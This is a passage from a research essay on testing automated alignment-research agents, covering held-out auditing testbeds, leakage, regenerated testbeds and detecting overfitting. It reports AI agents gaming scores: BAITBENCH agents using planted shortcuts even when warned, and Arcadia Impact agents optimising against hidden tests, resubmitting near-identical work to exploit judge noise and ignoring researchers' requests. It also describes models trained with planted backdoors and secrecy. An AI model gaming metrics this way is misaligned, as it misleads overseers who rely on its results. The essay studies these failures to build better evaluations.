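A strict pass mark will also reject good agents. An agent that finds 80% of the faults would miss a mark of 24 out of 30 about 39% of the time. With more targets, fewer weak agents would pass and fewer good ones would fail, but even 30 targets as good as the one in the auditing game would take 45 to 90 months of staff time by Marks's current estimate. Most laboratories will probably have to combine a few elaborate targets with many that take less time to build.

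Pass-or-fail feedback frustrates developers, who can't fix a problem they know nothing about. The tester can help by retiring the targets after the third look, or as soon as an answer leaks, moving them to the practice set and giving developers the transcripts. The tester should retire the behaviours along with the models, since an agent or its developers could recognise the same behaviour in a new model.

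### Who should hold the certification set?

A separate team within the laboratory could keep the held-out testbeds. It would have access to the laboratory's models, training methods and records of naturally occurring faults. But its members might reveal details to the developers in conversation, and they work for a company that wants its agent to pass. An outside evaluator has less reason to be lenient, though it may depend on the laboratory for access and might not be able to plant faults in the laboratory's best models.

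An outside evaluator that serves several laboratories also has to count their looks at the held-out set together. If five laboratories each get three looks, the set has had 15, and 15 mediocre agents are much more likely to produce a lucky pass than three are. Staff who move between laboratories may also take what they have learned with them.

If the agent runs on a model that only its developer can host, a held-out testbed can leak even when its files stay on the evaluator's computers. Every message between the agent and a target passes through the developer's servers, where it could end up in logs or in training data. The evaluator needs an agreement that the developer won't keep or read these messages, and preferably some way to check.

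Someone still has to read the transcripts, because an agent may find the answer in a way that nobody intended. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this solution contamination. It used an automated review tool to look for cases and had people confirm them, but warns that it may have missed some. The evaluator should be the one to read the transcripts, because a developer who read them would learn far more than whether the agent passed.

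Keeping a testbed secret prevents outsiders from finding its mistakes. A mistake like the mislabelled training data in AuditBench's first release could then distort certification decisions for years. Marks also regretted that the original auditing target was of limited use to other researchers while it remained unreleased. They were later able to study the replica, which showed that some questioning methods didn't carry over to another model.

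Critics also need to be able to judge whether a test measures anything worthwhile. In replies to Marks's essay, Richard Ngo argued that a bad metric is worse than none because it misleads researchers, and Ryan Greenblatt worried that auditing testbeds would differ too much from the most dangerous kinds of misalignment. People can make such criticisms without knowing the answers, but they need to know what kinds of fault the set contains and how the scorer grades reports.

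For research on auditing tools, openness usually matters more than secrecy, because other people need to repeat the comparisons. A certification set should stay secret while it is in use, but the evaluator can publish the pass rule, the grading instructions, the proportion of harmless models and a few retired examples from the start. A second outside group can inspect the live set in confidence. The evaluator can also publish a cryptographic hash of the files, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. After retiring the set, the evaluator can release it with a record of every time it was used, including the failures. Anyone can then use the hash to check that the released files are the ones the agents were tested on.

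## Can new testbeds be generated faster than agents learn them?

A held-out set stops being reliable after a few uses, so a laboratory that updates its research agent every month needs a steady supply of new testbeds. Anthropic describes a similar problem with tests of model behaviour in general, which take a long time to develop and then leak into training data or stop measuring what they were meant to measure. With regenerated testbeds, a program builds a new set for each round of testing, every agent takes it once, and the tester then retires it.

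Programs can probably build testbeds faster than agents memorise them. But an agent can also learn patterns in how a program builds testbeds, and those patterns may stay the same across thousands of them.

### Building a round

Suppose a tester wants 50 new target models. For each one, the program draws a behaviour and a construction method at random. One model might be trained on conversations to favour a brand of running shoe, and another might be trained on documents to give wrong dates for treaties. The two draws should be independent, because if commercial biases always came from conversations, an agent could narrow down the behaviour by recognising the method.

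AuditBench's pipeline trains each target model in two stages. The first plants a behaviour. To do this with documents, Claude Opus 4.1 writes about ten key facts and a story in which researchers discover the behaviour in the fictional PRISM-4, and Claude 3.5 Haiku expands these into 40,000 documents. To do it with conversations, Claude models generate 3,000 scenarios and simulate a short conversation for each. The designers add 3,000 ordinary conversations so that the target behaves normally most of the time. Training goes through this material once and adjusts only a small set of added weights. The second stage is secrecy training. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* reran both stages, so people other than the designers can use the pipeline.

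The tester then has to verify that each model has its behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues gave every model 50 scenarios designed to bring the behaviour out and scored the responses with a classifier. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that automates this kind of check for any behaviour a researcher can describe. A language model reads the description, works out what to look for and writes scenarios, each with an imaginary user and setting. As in Petri, a model then acts out each scenario with the target, and a judge scores the conversation. The team devised and generated suites for four behaviours, including self-preservation and sabotage, in a few days.

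To validate Bloom, Gupta and colleagues instructed Claude models to adopt ten quirks. Bloom distinguished the quirky models from ordinary Claude models for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model already showed about as often. A tester who found this overlap would have to drop the testbed, because nobody could tell the planted self-promotion from the model's own.

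Checking that nothing else obvious has changed is harder, because the tester doesn't know what to look for. After correcting their training data, Sheshadri and colleagues examined three of the retrained models, which kept 95.4% of the original Llama's performance at following instructions. But the models sometimes made up facts, such as the number of parameters in PRISM-4, or wandered off topic. An agent could learn to treat such lapses as a sign of tampering. The tester can make this less useful by training some models the same way on harmless material, so that the lapses also appear in models with nothing to find.

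To calibrate difficulty, the tester has an agent that isn't being tested attempt each target several times, then replaces the targets that the agent always or never solves. Each candidate then takes the test once, and the tester retires both the models and the behaviours afterwards.

A pipeline that builds testbeds in days suits narrow faults. It will mostly produce simpler targets than the one in the auditing game of Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, which took months to build.

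### Lessons from generated video games

An agent that has memorised the answers to old testbeds can't rely on them in new ones. Reinforcement learning researchers have used video games to study whether new testbeds also work against an agent that has learned patterns in how the generator builds them.

In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) showed that agents can memorise the levels they train on. An agent trained on a single level of a game based on Zelda scored 7.0 out of a possible 8 on that level, but between −0.6 and 0.1 on four other levels by human designers.

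Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how many training levels agents need to avoid overfitting. They used CoinRun, a game with program-generated levels in which a character avoids obstacles to collect a coin. Agents overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels and still noticeably with 16,000. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the work to 16 games and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to do as well on new levels as on familiar ones. Agents that always trained on levels in the same order became competent at the first several, but testing them on levels in a random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general.

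These agents had no prior training and learned from screen images. A research agent built on a language model starts with a great deal of prior knowledge, so it may need far fewer testbeds. If it did need 10,000, training that many document-based targets with AuditBench's recipe would take 400 million documents.

Generating more levels doesn't help with features that the generator never varies. Justesen and colleagues trained an agent on generated levels of Frogs, a game about crossing roads and rivers. The agent won 57% of difficult generated levels but none of the human-designed ones. They call this overfitting "on a higher level", because the agent overfits to the generator instead of to particular levels. In another game, Solarfox, agents did about as well on human-designed levels as on generated ones, so how well agents transfer depends on how closely the generated levels resemble human-designed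 ones.

CoinRun's generator always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, moved the coin after training, and the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level because it had learned to go right. Training on more levels of the same kind doesn't fix this. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a script that only moved right and jumped at random.

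A small change to the generator helped much more. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents became far better at finding it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. But the variation has to be wide enough. In a maze game, agents kept heading for the corner where the cheese usually was until it could appear over quite a large area.

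A regenerated version of AuditBench should therefore include some harmless models and give its targets different names and makers. But a generator's output may contain many other patterns less obvious than the position of a coin. Publishing retired rounds makes those patterns easier to learn. After ten rounds of 50, a developer would have 500 examples of what the generator tends to plant and how.

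### Refreshed benchmarks for language models

Some language model benchmarks regularly replace their questions so that models can't have trained on all the answers. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) takes material from sources such as recent maths competitions, news articles and scientific abstracts. Each monthly update replaces about a sixth of the questions and keeps the new ones private for a month. To limit the work, its team keeps at most 50 models on the leaderboard and favours tasks that a program can refresh. One such program inserts typos into new abstracts for the model to correct. A model that learned which typos the program tends to insert would do well on every new abstract.

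LiveBench has continued to grow. It started with six categories, and *Position* (2026), a paper about the evidence behind claims of record results, collected its scores for 58 models in seven. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live are also still adding tasks. Other projects have fallen behind. LiveCodeBench collects dated programming problems so that testers can use only those published after a model's training data end. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), its latest release stops at April 2025, so models with later training data may already have seen any of its problems. The latest set from LiveCodeBench Pro, a related benchmark, covers July to September 2025.

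*EsoLang-Bench* (2026), which tests models on deliberately obscure programming languages, set out a more detailed plan. It scheduled an update every six months from November 2026, each with at least 40 new private problems and a rerun of every reported model. The leaderboard would never reveal which private problems a model had solved. But the new problems would come from the same distribution of algorithms as the public ones, so the plan protects better against leaked answers than against a model that has learned the problem types.

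Results from refreshed benchmarks are often hard to interpret. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), 32 of 38 models did worse on medical cases published after their training data ended than on the full set, though the largest drop was only about 4%. Some models may have seen the older cases in training, but medicine also changes, so even a model that hadn't seen them could do worse on newer ones. *LLMEval-Fair* (2026) ranked nearly 60 models over 30 months and reports that the ranking was very stable, which is some evidence that models can still be compared when the questions change.

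### Comparing one round with the next

A simple before-and-after comparison can suggest contamination where there is none. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) scored five leading models on forecasting questions whose outcomes became known only after the models' training data ended, so none could have memorised the answers. Four still failed the usual check for contamination because they scored higher on the earlier questions. They probably did so because models know more about the period just before their training data ends. Zhang and Stadie prove that a tester can't distinguish this effect from contamination using scores alone, however many questions they ask.

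One of their remedies is a control, a second model that can't have seen the answers but whose performance should otherwise change over time in the same way. The tester subtracts the control's change in performance from that of the model under test. When the researchers leaked answers to one of two twin models, their methods detected the leak and found nothing in the clean twin.

An unchanged reference agent can serve the same purpose for regenerated testbeds. In this invented example, a developer updates an agent between two rounds.

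| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's agent | 70% | 60% |
| Unchanged reference agent | 50% | 35% |
| Developer's lead | 20 points | 25 points |

The top row shows that the developer's agent scored 10 points lower after the update. The unchanged reference agent fell by 15 points, so the second round was probably harder. Relative to the reference, the developer's agent gained 5 points. With 50 independent testbeds in each round, the standard error of that gain could be as large as 14 points, so the update may have made no difference, but after adjusting for the reference there is no sign that it did harm.

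Rounds can also get harder by design. White and colleagues tend to replace LiveBench's oldest and easiest tasks, so an unchanged model should gradually score lower.

A reference agent that found only 6% of the faults in the first round could lose at most 6 points in the second, and the developer would wrongly attribute the rest of the tested agent's drop to the update. Zhang and Stadie similarly warn that a control that is too weak makes contamination look worse than it is. A reference that relies on text completion would also mislead, because its score would collapse in a round with few document-trained targets. Every part of the reference has to stay the same, including the underlying model, which favours a model whose weights the tester can store over one that a company may alter or withdraw.

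A tester can add a few secret anchors, which are old testbeds mixed into each new round. If an agent does as well as before on the anchors but worse on the new testbeds, the new ones are probably harder. Reusing anchors breaks the rule of using each testbed once, so the tester should replace them gradually and never reveal which they are. An agent that suddenly improves only on the anchors may have had access to them. With five anchors, the tester can detect only large changes, because the standard error of a score on five testbeds is about 22 points.

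Building the same testbed more than once also helps. If an agent solves one copy of a running-shoe model and fails on another trained on newly written conversations, some of its score depends on chance differences in how the copies were built. Rebuilding testbeds from some of last round's recipes can show whether the pipeline has changed, for instance because a new version of a language model now writes the documents. Similarly, Gupta and colleagues use Bloom to generate three suites for each behaviour and report that the results usually vary little between suites.

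### How many independent tests are there?

Testbeds from one generator share its habits. If those habits happen to suit an agent, they raise its score on all of the testbeds together. A standard formula gives the number of independent tests that would be equally informative:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of testbeds and r is the correlation between the results on any two of them. When r = 0, success on one testbed doesn't predict success on another, and when r = 1, the agent solves either all of them or none.

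With 100 testbeds and a correlation of r = 0.2 between them, the effective number of independent testbeds is 100 / 20.8, or about 4.8. If an agent scores 70%, treating the testbeds as independent gives a standard error of 4.6 points, but the true figure is about 21. Generating another 900 testbeds would raise the effective number only to 5.0, because it cannot exceed 1/r.

Adding generators helps much more. Suppose five unrelated generators make 20 testbeds each, and results correlate at 0.2 within a generator but not between generators. Each group of 20 is then worth about 4.2 independent tests, and all 100 are worth about 21. If results from different generators also correlate slightly, at 0.05, the total falls to about 11. Such a correlation could easily arise if the same people wrote the list of behaviours for all five generators.

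A tester can't measure this correlation with a single generator, because the generator's biases affect every testbed alike and the results can look exactly like independent draws. Measuring it requires comparing several generators, and with only a few the estimate will be rough.

Variations on a single scenario have the same problem. With Bloom's diversity setting at 0.2, a suite of 50 tests consists of ten scenarios in five versions each. If results on versions of the same scenario correlate at 0.8, the 50 tests are about as informative as 12 independent ones.

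### Correlated evidence about safety

Bowkis and colleagues argued in May 2026 that the same kind of mistake could make an assessment of a whole AI system dangerously overconfident. They consider a plan in which agents produce much of the evidence that the next, more capable model isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). The evidence comes from proxies, such as honesty tests and experiments on models with planted faults, and someone has to combine many results into one probability.

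That probability can be badly wrong even if every result is correct. In their example, an agent writes ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming. The risk looks low if the papers are independent, but it is much higher if they all rely on the same doubtful theory of how models behave.

The effect can be large, as in this example with invented numbers. Before reading the papers, an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming. A safe model would always produce a favourable paper, and a scheming model would do so half the time. If the ten papers are independent and all favourable, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case all ten papers would be favourable regardless, the chance of scheming falls only to about 9%. A thousand more papers based on the same theory would leave it at about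 9%.

The best reply is that an assessor who knows about the correlation can allow for it, as this calculation does. Engineers who write safety cases can already map which pieces of evidence depend on one another, using Bayesian belief networks. An assessor could also rely on a few decisive experiments instead of hundreds of papers. Human researchers share assumptions too, so the problem is no reason to reject automated research in particular.

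Bowkis and colleagues accept much of this but doubt it is enough. Agents with the same weights and training data probably share more errors than human researchers do. Some dependencies are hard to spot because they appear only among groups of papers, with no correlation between any two. If an agent selects the decisive papers, the assessor has to trust its selection. As a possible remedy, they suggest having an agent condense a body of research into a few new results that people can check. The developers would score these results by how well another agent could use them to predict the original conclusions.

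Generating new planted testbeds is a convincing answer to overfitting when the tester can vary the suspected cause. For example, building the same faults in several ways shows how much an agent's success depends on the construction method. But generating more planted testbeds can't test whether planted faults resemble natural ones, because every planted testbed depends on that assumption.

### When one model family does everything

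AuditBench used Claude models to write the training material, investigate the targets and judge whether the targets had confessed. In Bloom's main results, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the scenarios, ran the conversations and scored them, and some of the tested models were also Claude models.

Using the same language model to create testbeds and to run the agent can inflate the agent's score even if no answers leak. Suppose a tester asks a language model to invent a commercial bias, and it tends to choose kitchen appliances. An agent built on the same model will tend to try kitchen appliances early, so it will find the Corvex model's fault sooner than it would find a bias towards an insurance company. If the same model also grades the reports, it may give higher marks to wording like its own. White and colleagues note that language models often favour their own answers, and they avoid the problem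 in LiveBench by using only questions with objectively correct answers. Planting a property reduces such favouritism because the judge only has to compare the report with a known answer.

Tests with Bloom show that the choice of model can matter a lot. When Gupta and colleagues had four models write questions to test for political bias, Claude and Grok mostly asked for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly asked about policy. In another test, different models ran conversations based on the same scenarios. One target had instructions to become increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. When GPT-5 ran the conversations, this target's score differed from the ordinary model's by only about 1 point, compared with about 6 points when the other models ran them.

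A lower score with a new generator is therefore weak evidence of overfitting, because the generator may make worse tests. Testing agents from two model families on testbeds from both is more informative. Suppose a Claude-based agent finds 70% of the faults in Claude's testbeds and 55% in GPT's, while a GPT-based agent finds 60% in Claude's and 65% in GPT's. Each agent does better on its own family's testbeds, so neither set is harder for both agents.

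People should also check the judges. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 conversations by hand and compared the results with scores from 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. But the team had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which gave both models an advantage.

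Using several model families can't fill gaps that they all share. None of the set-ups that Gupta and colleagues tried for the political questions produced many on cultural topics. The models had much the same instructions and have probably learned from much of the same text. People could fill some of these gaps by writing part of each round themselves, starting from faults that developers have found in real models. This would be slower than rerunning the program, and the supply of new testbeds would then depend on how quickly people could think of new kinds of fault and new ways to plant them.

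## How can research skill be told apart from suite-specific tricks?

New testbeds can share a weakness with the old ones, so a tester also needs to know how an agent gets its answers. Research skill consists of habits that should help even on a problem unlike any the agent has seen.

One research skill is choosing informative experiments. An agent that suspects that a model favours the brand Corvex could describe to it a Corvex kettle that is clearly worse than its rival, because a biased model and a fair one should then give different advice. The agent should also rule out other explanations, for instance by swapping the brand names to see whether the model responds to the name or to the product. It should state its uncertainty accurately, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it says it is 70% confident. It should also notice when a metric is flawed, for example that longer answers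 can raise a count of Corvex mentions.

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) propose a similar standard for scientific claims that agents help to produce. Agents would mainly search for ways a claim could fail, instead of building the most persuasive case for it.

### Comparing old and new testbeds

Suppose a developer has tuned two agents on the same suite. A tester runs both on new testbeds, along with an untuned reference agent that shows how much harder the new testbeds are.

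| Agent | Old suite | New testbeds | Drop | Drop beyond the reference's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned agent A | 80% | 55% | 25 points | 22 points |
| Tuned agent B | 62% | 58% | 4 points | 1 point |
| Untuned reference | 50% | 47% | 3 points | – |

Difficulty explains about 3 points of each drop, which leaves about 22 suite-specific points for A and 1 for B. Tuning did help A, which still beats the reference by 8 points on the new testbeds, but its lead was 30 points on the old suite. B's lead fell from 12 points to 11.

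This calculation assumes that the extra difficulty lowers every agent's score by the same number of points. If it lowers every agent's odds of success by the same proportion, it accounts for only 2 points of A's drop and leaves 23 unexplained. The two assumptions give similar results here, but the results could differ a lot if the reference's score had fallen by 20 points. The calculation also assumes that the new testbeds don't suit one agent's underlying model better than another's. If the new testbeds contain the same cue that A exploited in the old ones, its trick will still work and 22 points will be an underestimate.

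Some of the 22 points may be luck. If A was the best of many versions, its score of 80% was probably a little too high even as a measure of its performance on the original testbeds.

The error bars are wide. With 56 independent testbeds in each set and a correlation of 0.5 between two agents' results on the same testbed, the standard error of A's 22 points is about 9. The 95% interval runs from 4 to 40 points for A and from −17 to 19 for B. Narrowing A's interval to 10 points either side would take about 180 testbeds in each set. If each set amounts to only 14 independent tests, the standard error doubles to 18 points, and the comparison is too imprecise to establish even that A overfitted.

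*Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study of interpretability tools, notes that it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

### Targets with nothing to find

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from AI. In one demonstration, a simple classifier used the activations of a language model with random weights to partly predict whether film reviews were positive. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a system known to lack the mechanism in question.

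For a research agent, the equivalent is an empty testbed, a target where nobody has planted anything. An agent that has learned to report its strongest suspicion every time will do well on a suite like AuditBench but raise a false alarm on every empty testbed.

The empty targets need extra training similar to that of the planted models, so that traces of the training don't reveal which models have a planted behaviour. Kane and colleagues made five suitable pairs of models, each for a different bad behaviour. In one pair, the planted model stopped warning users about obvious dangers when its instructions said that nobody would review its answers. Its control had similar training but always gave the warning. The researchers tried ten standard attacks, such as writing the start of the model's answer for it, on all ten models. The attacks produced the bad behaviour about as often in the controls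 as in the planted models, so an agent that took a successful attack as proof would flag both about equally often.

*LoRA as Oracle* (2026) reports a test of this kind for a tool that looks for backdoors, hidden behaviours set off by a trigger. The tool raised false alarms on 12 of 48 clean models, or 25%, but with so few models its true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 40%. Even an agent with no false alarms on 20 empty targets could have a true rate of up to 14%.

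Empty targets also make it possible to test calibration. The tester asks for the probability p that each target has a planted fault, and calculates the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the target has a planted fault and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If half the targets have no planted fault, an agent that always says 90% scores 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%.

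An "empty" target may have a natural fault, so someone should test for the reported behaviour before counting each apparent false alarm against the agent.

### False clues and missing clues

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built 720 small models that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each model follows a hidden rule that uses between one and four of those facts. A third of the models learned to explain their real rule, a third learned no explanation, and the rest learned to give a decoy, a false explanation that points to the wrong answer because it is based on facts that the rule doesn't use.

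In one experiment, agents saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. Some agents also received the model's explanation, and others received the output of a tool that reads the model's internal activity. When the explanations were true, they helped at least as much as any of the tools. When they were false or missing, the best tools raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points compared with seeing only the ten decisions, while several popular tools gave no reliable benefit. Tuning an agent on a suite made only of honest models would therefore teach it to ask models for explanations and trust them.

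Zhong and colleagues' agents didn't choose their own experiments, but the same idea would work in a full audit. A tester could train the Corvex model to say, when asked, that it often flatters users. The tester would have to check that this training hadn't made the model start flattering users. A good investigator would then test for flattery, find little, and keep looking.

In cue removal, the tester suspects that an agent depends on a particular clue, such as the name PRISM-4, and builds each target twice, with and without it. Suppose an agent solves 24 of 30 targets with the clue and 12 without it. Ten targets are solved both ways, 14 only with the clue and 2 only without. If the clue made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 would happen about 0.4% of the time. Pairing targets this way gives much more information from a small number of testbeds than comparing two unrelated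 sets does.

An untuned agent should take the same test. If its performance drops as much as the tuned agent's, the clue was helping both agents, and tuning may not have increased dependence on it.

Removing a clue can also change how strongly a target shows its behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues matched their quirks for strength. They also gave ordinary outputs from each model to an investigator that didn't know the quirk, and excluded one group of models because their outputs revealed it. A tester who removes a clue needs similar checks. Even then, the test can only detect dependence on clues that somebody has thought of.

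### Shortcuts planted on purpose

*BAITBENCH*, from August 2026, measures how often agents take a shortcut that the tester has planted. The agents build models to predict a number or a label from 50 columns of data. They can check their score on a public test as often as they like, but they can't see their score on a hidden test where the shortcut fails.

In the first task, rows come in groups, like repeated measurements of the same person, and each group has its own offset. The 50 columns explain about 40% of the variation in the target, the group offsets another 40%, and the rest is noise. The public test contains groups from the training data, so an agent can look up their offsets, but the hidden test contains only new groups. In the second task, each public test row has near-copies in the training data with the same answer. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so no honest method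 can reliably beat 50%, and the agent should report that there is nothing to learn.

Seven agents each attempted 180 versions of these tasks. Half the runs included a rule against relying on leaks, duplicates or overlapping groups. Two language models then judged whether each final solution depended on a shortcut.

| Runs | Judged to be reward hacking |
|---|---|
| All | 57.1% |
| Overlapping groups | 82.5% |
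| Near-copies | 72.5% |
| Coin flips | 16.3% |
| Without the rule | 60.2% |
| With the rule | 54.0% |

The rule helped GPT-5.4 most, cutting its rate from 62% to 38%, and made no clear difference for most of the others. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it didn't help either. Yet in 59% of the runs that both judges called reward hacking, the agent had written about the shortcut or questioned its own method. These agents often understood enough to reject the result but submitted it anyway.

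Not all of this is cheating. Using a person's earlier measurements to predict a later one is ordinary practice, and agents without the rule weren't told that the hidden test would contain new groups. The 54.0% is more serious because those agents were explicitly warned. The figure for coin flips, however, understates how often agents broke the rules. They frequently used the public test labels to choose between models, which their instructions forbade, but the judges counted this only if it affected the final solution.

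The gap between public and hidden scores is more useful for detecting tricks than the judges' verdict on cheating. On the tasks scored by accuracy, the median gap was 25 points in runs judged to be reward hacking and 0.5 points in the others. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so this doesn't independently confirm their verdicts, but the gap can be measured without judging what the agent intended.

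A similar test for alignment agents could give every target in a practice suite an irrelevant feature, such as a tendency to mention the weather, that reveals which fault the target has. The hidden targets would have the same faults but lack the feature or pair it with different faults. An agent that learned to rely on the feature instead of investigating would fail on them.

### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

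Agents can also exploit noise in a score, even when no shortcut has been planted. In August 2026, Arcadia Impact's alignment team examined three projects in which four to six Claude agents worked in parallel, typically for about 16 hours. The agents made a couple of hundred submissions per run, each with a hypothesis and a result, and a leaderboard showed each submission's score on a hidden test.

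The team also used check-ins, in which they copied an agent's conversation partway through a run and asked the copy what it was working on. A judge model compared the agent's stated goal and its behaviour with what the human researcher wanted. It gave 0 to an agent pursuing only the measurement and 100 to one pursuing the intended result.

In the first project, the agents had to teach a model bundles of invented associations. If a bundle linked red, dogs and triangles, the model should be able to fill in whichever one was missing. Scores rose steadily and the researcher thought the run had gone well, but drops in the check-in scores led the team to discover three problems. One agent had abandoned its own experiment to copy a competitor. Another had dismissed the public test as uninformative and begun optimising directly against the hidden one. A third had decided that the hidden score was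 mostly noise and made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row, hoping for a lucky result.

In the second project, the agents had to plant a backdoor that would survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost immediately, so they invented harder tests and used them to develop a method that survived random fine-tuning. The team considered this by far the most successful of the three projects, and a repeat with one fewer agent went similarly.

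The team argues that the agents did better research because they could no longer raise the score. This is plausible, but the projects differed in many other ways, and the backdoor task may have been easier to turn into good research. A fairer test would give agents the same task with and without room to improve the score.

The agents' descriptions of their work also became very hard to understand as the runs went on. Scoring a fresh agent's attempt to reproduce the method from written instructions, much as Bertran and colleagues did, would give the original agents a reason to write more clearly.

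In the third and most open-ended project, the agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were adopting Claude's opinions, and a language model scored the post. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed apart from its wording. The agents had worked out that the judge's scores varied from one reading to the next, so they kept resubmitting the same text. If that variation had a standard deviation of 3 points, 150 identical submissions would raise the best score by about 8 points on average.

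The team intervened to ask for better research, but the agents kept following their original instruction to maximise the score. A longer rerun with a different Claude model and no interventions had much the same result. The task may have encouraged this behaviour, since it fixed the conclusion before anyone gathered evidence.

The researcher had dismissed the rerun, but the check-ins showed some real work. After a restart cleared its memory of the run, one agent stopped resubmitting posts and collected data from an online forum to analyse. Then it lost first place on the leaderboard and went back to trying to raise its score. The same model could do research, so its low-value submissions were better evidence of how it would behave while competing for a noisy score than of its ability.

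Asking an agent about its goals is a weak test on its own. The agent can lie, or describe its goals in whatever way it expects the questioner to like. The question may also influence the answer. For example, asking whether the agent would behave differently without a competition suggests that the competition is a problem. A bad answer is a good reason to read the logs, but a good answer provides little reassurance.

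The record of submissions is harder to fake. A program can count how many submissions differ only in their random seed, and a person can see whether a new submission tests an idea or repeats an old one.

### Scoring the research process

A tester can examine an agent's reasoning as well as its submissions. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied more than 25,000 runs on scientific tasks such as identifying chemicals and planning simulations. A language model labelled the steps in each agent's reasoning, such as forming a hypothesis, testing it or changing a belief. Agents gathered evidence and then ignored it in 68% of the labelled runs, and they revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%.

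These figures describe GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, which newer models have since overtaken. The labels also don't always identify bad research. Agents ignored evidence more often in routine tasks (82%) than in tasks that required testing hypotheses (60%), and ignoring a routine result may do no harm. An agent trained to improve these numbers could also learn to write down a hypothesis, a test and a revision for every problem without letting any of them affect its conclusion.

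*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well an agent chooses experiments by the results they produce. Its eight AI research tasks include choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The agent under test decides what to try and interprets the results, but a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs the experiments. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing on one GPU. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task is the standard.

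The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs to reach a score / computing time the agent needs to reach it

If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and the agent needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

This is strong evidence that current agents can choose productive experiments, but they may be weaker at other parts of research. The strongest human experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and disregarded any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, whose multiplier was about 1.7 on the seven tasks it attempted, rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. An agent can therefore use computing time more efficiently than an expert and still be worse at recognising when an improvement is due to chance.

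TasteVal has better protection against overfitting than most suites. Agents see a validation score while they work, but a separate hidden test determines the result. Jaffe and Sherburn also keep the tasks secret. An automated auditor found no cheating in the final submissions of the four newest frontier models it checked. The tasks and prompts were designed to discourage cheating, so this doesn't show how the same models would behave elsewhere.

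Agents could still overfit to TasteVal over time, because it has only eight tasks. The overall multiplier is a geometric mean, so a trick that made an agent ten times as efficient on one task would raise it by a third. A lab could also train its agents on many similar tasks with clear goals and quick, reliable scores. That might teach real skill, but TasteVal couldn't show whether the skill would carry over to messier problems.

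Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this by hiding the validation data and the scoring method on four tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the agents were compared with experts who had seen their own scores. In almost every run, the agents built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, which often predicted the hidden score poorly. A tester could use this design to find out whether an agent can recognise and replace a bad metric.

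An auditing version could count how many experiments an agent needs to identify a planted fault. But an agent that had memorised the likely faults would look extremely efficient, so the count would mean little unless some targets had unfamiliar faults and others had none.

TasteVal also doesn't test whether an agent can choose a worthwhile problem. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark comes closer, with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals that experienced researchers have compared. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's labels 77% of the time. A model tuned to score well above that might have better judgement or might have learned the labellers' preferences.

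### Why complexity is a poor warning sign

Neither of Anthropic's two studies of automated researchers gives much support for treating a method's growing complexity as a sign of overfitting. The idea comes from how people often overfit, by adding one small adjustment after another.

Wen and colleagues measured complexity in three ways: Claude's ratings of the code, the number of lines and the length of a simplified description. By all three measures, complexity levelled off while scores kept rising. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the complexity of each of their 1,601 methods from 1 to 100. A single standard training step was rated at most 15, while a method with six or more interacting parts was rated above 80. Complexity rose during the search on all ten alignment failures, and more complex methods tended to score higher. This was largely because both complexity and scores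 rose over time. Among methods from the same stage of a search, the relationship weakened or reversed.

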